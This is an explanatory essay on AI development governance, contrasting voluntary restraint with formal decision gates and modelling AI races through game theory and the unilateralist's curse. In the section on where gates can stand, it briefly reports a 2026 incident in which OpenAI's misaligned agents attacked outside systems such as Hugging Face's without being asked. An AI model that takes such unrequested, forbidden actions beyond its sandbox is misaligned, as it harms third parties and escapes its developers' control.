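# Personal Restraint and Institutional Decision Gates in High-Stakes AI Development

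## What is the difference between choosing to hold back and having to pass a gate?

Companies that build advanced AI systems decide at several points whether to go ahead with each one, such as before they start training it, let their own staff use it, or sell access to it. Some of these steps carry serious risks, because a capable system may help people break into computers or make biological weapons, and may act in ways its developers neither intended nor noticed. Researchers, company heads and governments disagree about who should be able to stop such a step, and on what grounds. They mostly disagree about frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

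Suppose a company has finished training a new model, and its engineers want to use it the next morning to write code and run experiments. In the first case, the chief executive reads the test results that evening, finds something she dislikes, and tells everyone to leave the model alone for two weeks. In the second, she doesn't have to say anything, because staff have no access to the model until a review committee has received a fixed set of test results and voted to grant it, which takes two weeks.

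A model can sit idle for two weeks because an executive chose to hold it back or because a committee has not yet approved it. If nobody had acted, the executive's engineers would have started work with the model, while the committee's engineers would have kept waiting. The executive or her successor can also end the wait at any time and for any reason, such as a competitor releasing something better. The committee may be timid or foolish, but someone has to bring it evidence before the engineers can start.

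The executive exercises restraint, which means choosing, because of the risks, to delay or not take a step in AI development that one is able to take. The committee operates a decision gate, a fixed point at which work stops by default until a named body has seen specified evidence and allowed the work to continue. The two can overlap, since a company that builds a gate shows restraint in doing so, but a gate whose committee approves everything doesn't restrain anyone. A gate is also not always the more cautious arrangement, because an executive can stop for a reason that no one wrote down beforehand, while a committee working through a list may miss a danger that is not on it.

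In November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, announced that the company had chosen to put off training its next model by at least six weeks. His essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), argued that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will stop at signs of trouble, either by choice or because a rule makes them. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei said he could extend it if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026), so the people who chose the delay will also decide when it ends.

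Those who choose to hold back also know things about the decision that others do not. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of training and would have spent those weeks on other work anyway. Another replied that staff would probably blow the whistle on a sham. Readers cannot tell from the announcement alone whether the pause was real. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, had already told Fortune (2026) that earlier slowdowns were a good first step, but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

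Several arrangements resemble gates but don't meet the definition. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that Amodei wants a law barring a significantly more capable model from helping to improve later models for its first 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself. This is a timer that runs out whether or not anyone has looked at the evidence, though an agency could extend it under Amodei's plan. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or release when the risk is unacceptable. Under that power, development would still proceed by default, so an overworked or badly informed agency would let a model through by doing nothing. Lifland still supports the power, arguing that companies cannot be the ones to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work for everyone else.

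### Whose restraint?

People often call restraint "personal" when they mean that it is somebody's own choice. The choice can belong to an individual, such as a researcher who refuses to join a project or an executive who says wait, to a company, as with Anthropic's delay, or to a country whose government holds back its own developers while other countries carry on. Restraint is unilateral when one person, company or country exercises it without depending on others to do the same. A choice made at one level usually binds those below it. When Anthropic chose to delay, an engineer there who disagreed had to go along with it. Similarly, a government that put every domestic developer behind a legal gate would leave those companies no choice, though its own restraint would still be unilateral if other countries did not join it.

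*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025), by a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote the paper in a personal capacity, gives a careful account of these differences. In its model, there is a limit to how powerful a system each developer can build safely, and the developer's job is to keep its most powerful system within that limit. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a cave coated in places with slime that gives off poison gas when touched. Safety research is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight that shows where the slime is, and "capability restraint" is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. Restraint does little good by itself, because someone also has to do the safety research, and a developer that cannot evaluate the risks will not know when to stop.

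Carlsmith's examples of capability restraint range from caution by single actors, through limits on their computing power or money, to mutual commitments that each side can check and rules that governments enforce. In a later essay in the same series, he sorts these into individual and collective restraint. Individual restraint is what a single actor, which can be a company or a whole country rather than one person, can do on its own. Collective restraint involves several actors who slow down because of their interactions with each other or with an outside party such as a regulator.

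Carlsmith describes two main forms of individual restraint. An actor that is ahead can "burn a lead" by slowing down and spending the time on safety without falling behind. Or it can drop out of the race, slowing or stopping even though others will overtake it. He lists several reasons an actor might drop out. The risk of going on may be too high. The actor may refuse to be the one who destroys humanity, even if somebody else will do it anyway. It may hope to ease the pressure on others a little, or want to follow the policy that everyone in its position ought to follow. A company that drops out can still do safety research and give it away, and would have more staff free to do it.

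Both forms have the great advantage of not needing anyone else's consent. Carlsmith also thinks individual restraint is less likely than collective restraint to concentrate power over AI in a few hands, because it doesn't require an authority that can make everyone comply. But a developer that holds back by using up its lead can do so only for as long as the lead lasts, which may not be long if every developer races to build one. And when a developer drops out, the others continue to create the danger it wanted to avoid.

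Whether a step has a gate doesn't depend on whether an actor slows down alone or with others. A company can put a strict gate in front of its own models even if its rivals have none, and several companies can informally agree to go slower without creating a gate. Carlsmith leans towards gates. He prefers a standing arrangement that applies again at each new level of capability and includes a workable way to earn permission to proceed, and he thinks it misleading to picture restraint as one long pause after which the race resumes as before. Within a country, he would have the law forbid a company from proceeding until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards.

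### Where a gate can stand

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards for each. Finer stages help when deciding where to stop: the start of pretraining, reinforcement learning, internal deployment, public release, and release of the weights. A company can take back less as the model moves through these stages.

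Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. A company that waits before starting loses only time. Once training is under way, it can still stop, delete everything and write off the computing bill. At a gate this early, there is no model to test, but a reviewing body can look at the previous model, forecasts and the company's readiness. Anthropic's November delay came at this point, for reasons of that sort. Amodei wanted better alignment (the model behaving as people intend) and better protection for the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

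In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Developers can go back to an earlier saved copy if they dislike the result. But during this stage the model also runs programs and looks for ways to raise its score. For the research stage, OpenAI relies on sandboxes, which are closed computing environments meant to contain a model's actions. Deleting the model undoes its training but not the effects of any action that reached outside the sandbox.

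In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, treated the episode as a warning to the whole industry. The main driver was a highly capable research model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. A gate at public release, however strict, would not have stopped that model, because OpenAI used it only internally.

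Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that it can last weeks or months, and note that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. This is the step in the story of the executive and the committee. A company can close staff accounts in minutes, but it can't as easily find and remove all the code the model has written into its systems, and it can't unlearn research results the model helped produce, which may already have shaped the next model.

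Companies differ on what they check before they begin broad internal use of a model. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), one developer answered that outside safety tests had finished before broad internal use began, and another that they had finished only afterwards. A third chose the option that outside tests for some dangers, including hacking ability and scheming, had come first. Tests that finish after broad internal use begins may still inform the decision to sell the model, but they come too late to inform the decision to use it widely in-house.

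A company can reverse a public release fairly easily if it keeps the weights and customers reach the model over the internet. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued export controls that forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its top models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the order but took the models offline. Withdrawing a model stops further use, but it doesn't undo a break-in that someone has already committed with the model's help or erase the answers that customers have saved.

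A developer can also release a model in stages, with someone else deciding on each stage. Later that June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the US government's request. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reported that the government would approve access "customer by customer". OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, and it followed an executive order under which companies could choose to give the government early access to new models for up to 30 days. Even if it is called voluntary, approval of each customer is much closer to a gate than early access, which only lets officials examine a model. A full gate would also specify the evidence on which officials decide.

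Nobody can take back model weights once a company has published them, because anyone can keep a copy, run it on their own machines and train the safeguards out of it. Theft has the same result without any decision by the company, so poor security can make every gate at the later stages ineffective. Publication is the only stage at which a wrong approval is permanent, and it is also when reviewers have the most evidence. They have the least at the start of pretraining, when a mistake is easiest to correct. A developer that wants both good evidence and the ability to reverse a mistake therefore needs more than one gate, and the gate at internal deployment matters more than its low public profile suggests.

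### Frameworks, thresholds and the race

Most large developers have already written down some of the conditions under which they would hold back. They do this in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The evaluation group METR compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found protections for model weights, safeguards against misuse and conditions for halting a planned deployment.

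They also contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, that trigger stricter safeguards or a stop. A typical threshold is the ability to give real help to an amateur making a biological weapon. A threshold sets when something must happen, but it becomes part of a gate only if somebody has to confirm, before work continues, that the model is below the threshold or that the safeguards are in place.

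Companies write and apply these policies while competing closely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, based in the United States and Britain, lead the field, and the strongest Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei said the American companies were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a developer with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it by waiting six weeks.

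Such narrow margins tempt companies to race, which means cutting safety work or taking more risk to reach a capability before competitors do. A company that moves fast because its safety work went well is not racing. But money and the fear of who would win otherwise push companies to race, and their employees feel that pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. The statement says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

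If they are right about the pressure, rivals may overtake the executive who tells her engineers to wait a fortnight, and she may give in before it ends. Can restraint by a single person, company or country prevent racing at all? And what would make that restraint last after the person who chose it leaves or changes her mind?

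## Why do developers who fear the risks still race?

Several heads of leading AI companies have warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, while spending billions to build it. Hypocrisy would explain this, but so would game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each developer can sincerely fear where a race leads and still have a reason to join it.

### Two kinds of trap

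In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Katja Grace's 2022 essay for AI Impacts, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes a simple arms race that works this way. A country loses one unit by building weapons, but takes ten units from its neighbour if it ends up with more weapons. A country that arms alone therefore gains 9. If both arm, each loses 1, whereas neither would lose anything if both stayed unarmed. But neither dares to stay unarmed, because it would lose 10 if only the other armed.

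In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares gets nothing. Each hunter therefore does best by making the same choice they expect the other to make. The game has two equilibria, both hunting the stag or both hunting hares, in which neither hunter can do better by changing course alone. Which one they reach depends on how much they trust each other.

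Players in a prisoner's dilemma need something from outside to change their payoffs, such as a treaty with penalties, in order to cooperate. In a stag hunt, each player already wants to cooperate as long as the other does, and mainly needs good reason to believe the other will.

People who think the AI race is unstoppable tend to describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that any arms control would be "extremely unstable" because a country that fell months behind might never catch up. The post argues that this ignores how the danger of AI changes the payoffs. Grace had shown the effect by changing one rule of her arms race so that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses everything. A country that builds alone can expect to lose 1,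 so it would rather not start. If its neighbour builds, it can expect to lose 6 by building and 10 by abstaining, so it builds too. With the payoffs in the AI Impacts essay, the game turns back into an arms race if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and nobody should build at all if it is above 90%.

### A race with numbers

Carlsmith uses a similar example, in which two countries could each rush to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). If you build it first, there is a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a world that you lead. If your rival builds it first, there is a 60% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of a world that your rival leads. If neither of you rushes, the risk of extinction falls to 10%, and otherwise the future is somewhere between those two worlds.

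Carlsmith doesn't say how good each of these worlds would be, so these values are only illustrative. Let extinction count as 0, a world you lead as 1, a world your rival leads as 0.5, and a shared one as 0.75. Suppose also that if you both rush, each of you is equally likely to finish first.

If you and your rival both hold back, you have a 90% chance of a shared world worth 0.75 to you, for an expected value of 0.675. If you rush alone, you have a 50% chance of a world you lead, worth 1 to you, for an expected value of 0.5. If your rival rushes alone, you have a 40% chance of a world worth 0.5 to you, for an expected value of 0.20. If you both rush, you get 0.5 half the time and 0.20 the other half, for an average of 0.35.

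| Your expected payoff | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Each developer does best by matching its rival, holding back if the rival holds back and rushing if the rival rushes. This differs slightly from the hunters' story, because a developer that rushes gains more when its rival holds back than when its rival also rushes. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, counts such variants as stag hunts too, since each player must still decide whether to trust the other.

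If p is the probability that your rival holds back, you get 0.675p + 0.20(1 − p) by holding back and 0.50p + 0.35(1 − p) by rushing. The two are equal when p is about 0.46, so holding back is the better choice only if you think your rival is more than about 46% likely to do the same.

Most developers have more than one rival, which makes this threshold harder to meet. Suppose a developer has four rivals who decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the outcome by rushing. For the developer to hold back, the chance that all four rivals do so must be at least 46%, which means each must be about 82% likely to hold back. If the developer thinks each is only 75% likely to, it puts the chance that all four will at 32%, so it rushes, even though it believes that rushing carries at least an even chance of extinction and that each rival will probably hold back. In practice, companies watch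 each other, so their choices are not independent. If all four rivals always made the same choice, a 46% chance that they hold back would again be enough.

The more you dread a rival winning, the more you must trust it to hold back before you would hold back too. If you thought a world led by your rival was as bad as extinction, you would have to be 59% sure that a single rival would hold back, instead of 46%. But you would still prefer to hold back if your rival did, because a rival who isn't building can't win. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this point against the claim that fear of losing forces everyone to race.

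Confidence in one's own safety work does more harm. Suppose each country puts the risk of its own rush at 30% and the other's at 60%. Rushing against a rival who holds back now has an expected payoff of 0.70, compared with 0.675 if both hold back, so each country rushes whatever it expects the other to do. When both rush, each expects only 0.45. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, and it arises because each country believes it is more careful than the other, which cannot be true of both.

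Carlsmith also describes a more hopeful possibility, that two rushed projects may be more dangerous than one because either could fail on its own. If the 50% and 60% risks were independent and both projects had to go well, humanity would survive only 20% of the time. Rushing when the other developer rushes would then be worth 0.15, less than the 0.20 from holding back. Developers with these beliefs would not rush.

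### One player who isn't worried

The argument changes if one player doesn't share the fear. Suppose your rival thinks the risk is 1% no matter who builds the AI or how fast. If you hold back, it values rushing at 0.99 and holding back at 0.74. If you rush, it values rushing at 0.74 and holding back at 0.50. It will therefore rush whatever you do. It also has no reason to sign an agreement, because it values both of you rushing exactly as highly as both of you holding back. Carlsmith notes that an actor like this fits neither game, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma would at least welcome a deal.

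Your own fear now gives you a reason to rush. You know that your rival will rush, so holding back is worth 0.20 to you and rushing is worth 0.35. You therefore rush too, just as a developer that dismisses the danger would.

In the forum post's model, mutual restraint preserves the present, and whether a player builds against a restrained rival depends on his estimate of the risk and how he weighs victory against doom. If he thinks doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, he will build only if he puts the risk below 10%. One reader objected that leaders may not be this cautious, since someone who hopes superintelligence will save him from dying of old age has much to gain by hurrying. If he values victory as highly as he fears doom, he will build at any risk below 50%. Two developers who both put the risk at 20% can therefore disagree about whether to race, even if both understand the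 evidence and each other's position.

Expecting a rival to race can also be a reason to race. In a stag hunt, a government gives its opponent a reason to defect by announcing that the opponent will obviously do so. Carlsmith thinks habitually calling AI an arms race is harmful for this reason, although he doesn't claim that the real incentives favour slowing down.

### How much safety will racers give up?

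Besides choosing whether to hold back or rush, each developer decides how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of that decision, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

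A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its precautions slightly, it becomes slightly more likely to win. Its AI also becomes more dangerous, but that matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n with n equal teams. When the gain and the loss balance, each team's safety level is μ/(en), capped at 1, where μ is the maximum capability and e is the enmity between teams. Below the cap, doubling either the number of teams or their enmity halves the safety level.

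Armstrong and colleagues then let each team learn its own capability, and finally everyone's. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2 and wins the race with an 80% chance of disaster. This result is uncomfortable because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

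Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capability ranges up to 2, twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity lowers the figures for five teams to 20%, 44% and 45%. Adding teams nearly always increases the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. For example, with capability ranging up to 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

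The teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, but this result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model for two countries and added luck, so that the weaker side sometimes wins. Countries that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are level and cut safety drastically. Unless a small lead almost guarantees victory, the first effect is stronger, and it is safer for both countries to see both capabilities than for each to know only its own. Ignorance of a rival's weakness can also lead people to support an unnecessary race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known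 that Germany would fail to build one.

### Does another competitor make it worse?

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about extra competitors. In his model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in a contest for a prize, but if any player loosens them past an unknown threshold, the technology destroys everyone. The chance of catastrophe therefore depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses.

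A player with stricter safety standards than the loosest player gives up some chance of winning and gains no safety in return. Every player therefore relaxes its standards until all are equally loose. They stop only when the player who most wants to win, whom Polborn calls the most reckless player, has no wish to relax further. The outcome would be the same if the other players became more cautious.

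Polborn illustrates such preferences with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. When Compton first heard that a bomb might ignite the oceans, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending mankind. Later he was willing to go ahead if the odds of such a catastrophe were below about three in a million. Polborn thinks most people will accept some risk of this kind for a good enough prize.

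The prize doesn't have to be large for developers to take risks. In his numerical example, each player values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. If strength counts heavily in the contest, his formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two players and 32% with five. If luck counts for more, the chances are about 7% and 4%. A developer with no competitor would take no risk, so the danger is greatest with two players. These figures assume that the players settle on the least dangerous equilibrium. Dropping every restriction is also an equilibrium, however many players compete.

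The two models differ on when carelessness does harm. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it does harm only if the careless team wins. Each extra rival makes a team less likely to win, and so lowers the expected harm from that team's carelessness. In Polborn's model, a careless player can destroy everyone, itself included, whether or not it would have won. The expected harm stays about the same however many rivals there are, while each extra rival makes it less likely that a little more strength will win the prize.

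The first model fits a world in which one AI gets so far ahead that nothing else matters. The second fits a world in which several companies' systems run side by side and any of them could escape control. The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was a small accident of the kind the second model describes, since it didn't depend on OpenAI winning the race. Even in that second world, extra competitors help only if none is more reckless than the most reckless existing one. Each new company adds another chance that one will be. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several judges decides for all.

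Polborn later co-wrote a gloomier model. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most mental work at least as well as people. As the number of firms grows, more of the industry's fixed pool of resources goes into speed, and the danger rises. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good.

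Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Bueno de Mesquita added that such a firm might sincerely want regulation, because limits that bind everyone relieve the pressure on each. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan expresses this logic mathematically. Each racer compares moving first with letting the other do so, and a shared catastrophe cancels out because it appears on both sides. This reasoning is sound if the rival will go ahead regardless, but if the rival would wait, it omits joint restraint, the option that matters most in Carlsmith's example because it cuts the risk from at least 50% to 10%.

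### What would make holding back pay?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI, asks what makes companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of care, which companies can do while competing on everything else. One of the five factors the paper identifies is trust, and the other four correspond to the four payoffs in a table like the one above. In Carlsmith's race with the illustrative values, moving each payoff by 0.1 in the helpful direction lowers the confidence you need in your rival from 46% to the level shown.

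| Factor | What it means | Confidence you then need |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | You think your rival likelier to hold back | Still 46%, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | Joint restraint is worth more | 35% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs you less | 22% |
| Low advantage | Rushing alone gains you less | 35% |
| Shared downside | A race is worse for both | 22% |

With these values, protecting a company that holds back alone helps more than raising the reward for joint restraint by the same amount. Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If a rival stands to gain less by rushing, you have better reason to trust it, and if it can see that you trust it, it has better reason to trust you. The same process works in reverse once trust starts to fall.

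Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, but they don't all skimp on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that regulators, courts and customers make safety failures expensive for the company responsible, which limits how much any company will cut safety. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI, where customers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

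### How far to trust the models

Askell and colleagues list several weaknesses in their analysis. It treats companies as either cooperating or defecting, when they can take more or less care. Companies may also neglect safety without deciding to. And it may be hard to tell whether a rival is keeping its word, so companies may not know when to respond.

In most of these models, the players also choose only once. Real developers make similar decisions with every new system, so they can build a reputation and respond to bad behaviour later. Askell and colleagues therefore think one-off games are too pessimistic, but they add that if AI advances fast enough, there may be little time for later rounds.

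A more basic assumption, that finishing first brings a large reward, may be wrong. Companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in many industries they have done better than the pioneer. The race may also have no end, so that a developer would have to keep working to stay ahead. If leading is worth little, a developer can take its time without losing much.

Carlsmith's example also treats holding back as doing nothing, but a company that slows down can spend the time on safety research that its rival uses too. Grace modeled this in one of the spreadsheets accompanying the AI Impacts essay. The opponent puts everything into speed, and a player that puts everything into safety has no chance of finishing first, but half of its safety work carries over to the opponent. Even if an unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the player does best by going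 as slowly as possible, because it is better off if the opponent wins fairly safely than if it wins unsafely itself. Grace doesn't think her models are very good, but she uses them to show that the right speed depends on details that slogans about winning leave out.

Very few studies have tested any of this on people. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, which describes a project that began in May 2023, states that nobody had yet used paid behavioural experiments to study AI risks. The project led to an online experiment in which 338 people played in pairs as rival companies, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026).

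In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved the player's company one step forward, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. After the fifth round, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

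Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people did not play more safely under the 90% ceiling than under the 60% one, and their general appetite for risk did not show in their choices. They often chose Unsafe even under the 90% ceiling, where two players who always did so could expect about 7 points each from a nine-round race, compared with 59 each for two who always chose Safe.

The best predictor of a player's move was the rival's last move. When the two were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds that the player would now choose Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both chose Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another. The pattern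 didn't appear after a player's own Unsafe move. Fernández Domingos and Han found both results by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and they warn against reading either as cause and effect.

The experiment supports the idea that people respond more to a rival's actions than to the size of the danger. But a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so one player's recklessness could not harm another. The participants were afraid of losing their own winnings. Whether people would race as readily if one player's gamble could wipe out everyone's winnings remains untested, as does the effect of adding a third or fourth player who thinks the danger is slight.

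## How much can one person's judgement or refusal achieve?

A dangerous step can go ahead even when no developer is racing to win. Suppose ten developers each hold a model that is too dangerous to release, and each will release its model only if it believes the world would be better off. Each judges independently and has only a 10% chance of mistaking its model for a safe one. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one releases its model.

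When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the group takes it too often, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the person who most overestimated the item's value.

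In the model, a step has a true value V, which may be negative. Each of N actors sees V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the result is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)^N. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. Good steps don't face the same problem, since one timid actor can't stop the others from taking them.

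Everyone in this model is altruistic and unbiased. Real developers also want money and prestige, and *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, points out that people overrate their own ideas. Those who act alone will also tend to be less reliable and less cautious, which makes them more likely to carry the step out badly. The ten developers might do better than the example suggests if they run similar tests and so make similar mistakes. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of a release would fall back to 10%, but asking one another for a second opinion would then be useless.

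The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse. When a good action requires everyone to take part, a single pessimist can block it, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. If ten developers must all consent to a joint safety agreement, one that wrongly thinks the agreement harmful can block it.

### Conformity as a remedy

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people acting for the common good in such a situation should make themselves less likely to act alone, or to block the others alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this.

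The simplest remedy is for developers to share their data and reasoning, which may reveal who has made a mistake. In the digital minds essay's example, ten organisations each have a 10% error rate. The essay assumes that letting insiders and outsiders search their plans for flaws cuts this rate to 3%, which raises the chance that none of them makes the mistake from 35% to 74%. But developers may not know who the others are, the information may be too dangerous to share, and well-informed people may still disagree.

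An actor who can't talk to the others can still take their likely judgements into account. Suppose a developer concludes that its model is safe to release. Its decision makes a difference only if the other nine have all concluded the opposite, and in that case it is probably wrong. It should therefore release only if its estimate of the value of release exceeds a cut-off above zero. If true values also follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best cut-off is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

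With four actors, moving the cut-off from 0 to 1 lowers the chance that somebody takes a step worth −1 from 50% to about 9%. A step worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time, because only one actor's estimate has to exceed the cut-off. Caution does little harm here, since each actor can rely on the others to take a clearly good step. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues on similar grounds that people mistake the curse for a collective-action flaw that affects any set of agents. Bostrom and colleagues accept that ideal reasoners can avoid it, but doubt that real people can do the calculation.

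Their last suggestion is that people defer in what they do but not in what they believe, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would help, because one ordinary judge is wrong less often than the most optimistic of ten. It would be more sensible to follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if no vote is possible, act as you think a majority would. If the ten developers voted, six or more would wrongly approve the model only about once in 7,000 cases. A review panel choosing a voting rule would have other things to consider too.

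In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

For AI, the hard part is deciding who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some people cannot take a step only because they judged it a bad idea and never acquired the means. If only frontier developers could vote on a frontier model, the vote would exclude everyone who thought such models too dangerous to build and nearly everyone who bears the risk. Deferring to national law has a similar weakness, because the country with the most favorable view of the technology will allow it.

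### When the lone dissenter is right

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on for further testing even if a computer model flags side effects, because several later stages exist to catch them. Entrepreneurs who ignore majority opinion mostly fail, but society gains from the few who succeed. Armstrong would worry about the curse where there is a small chance of enormous harm, where regulation is weak, and where a technology is too new to have been regulated. He thinks future AI meets all three conditions.

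A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, goes further, arguing that lone dissenters have usually done good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The post adds that dissenters already face prison, lawsuits and lost promotions, so a further norm of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, including that by their own principle Daniel Ellsberg should perhaps not have leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, since most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. They reply that people may remember the dissenters who succeeded better than those who did harm, and that a vote including outsiders might have backed Ellsberg.

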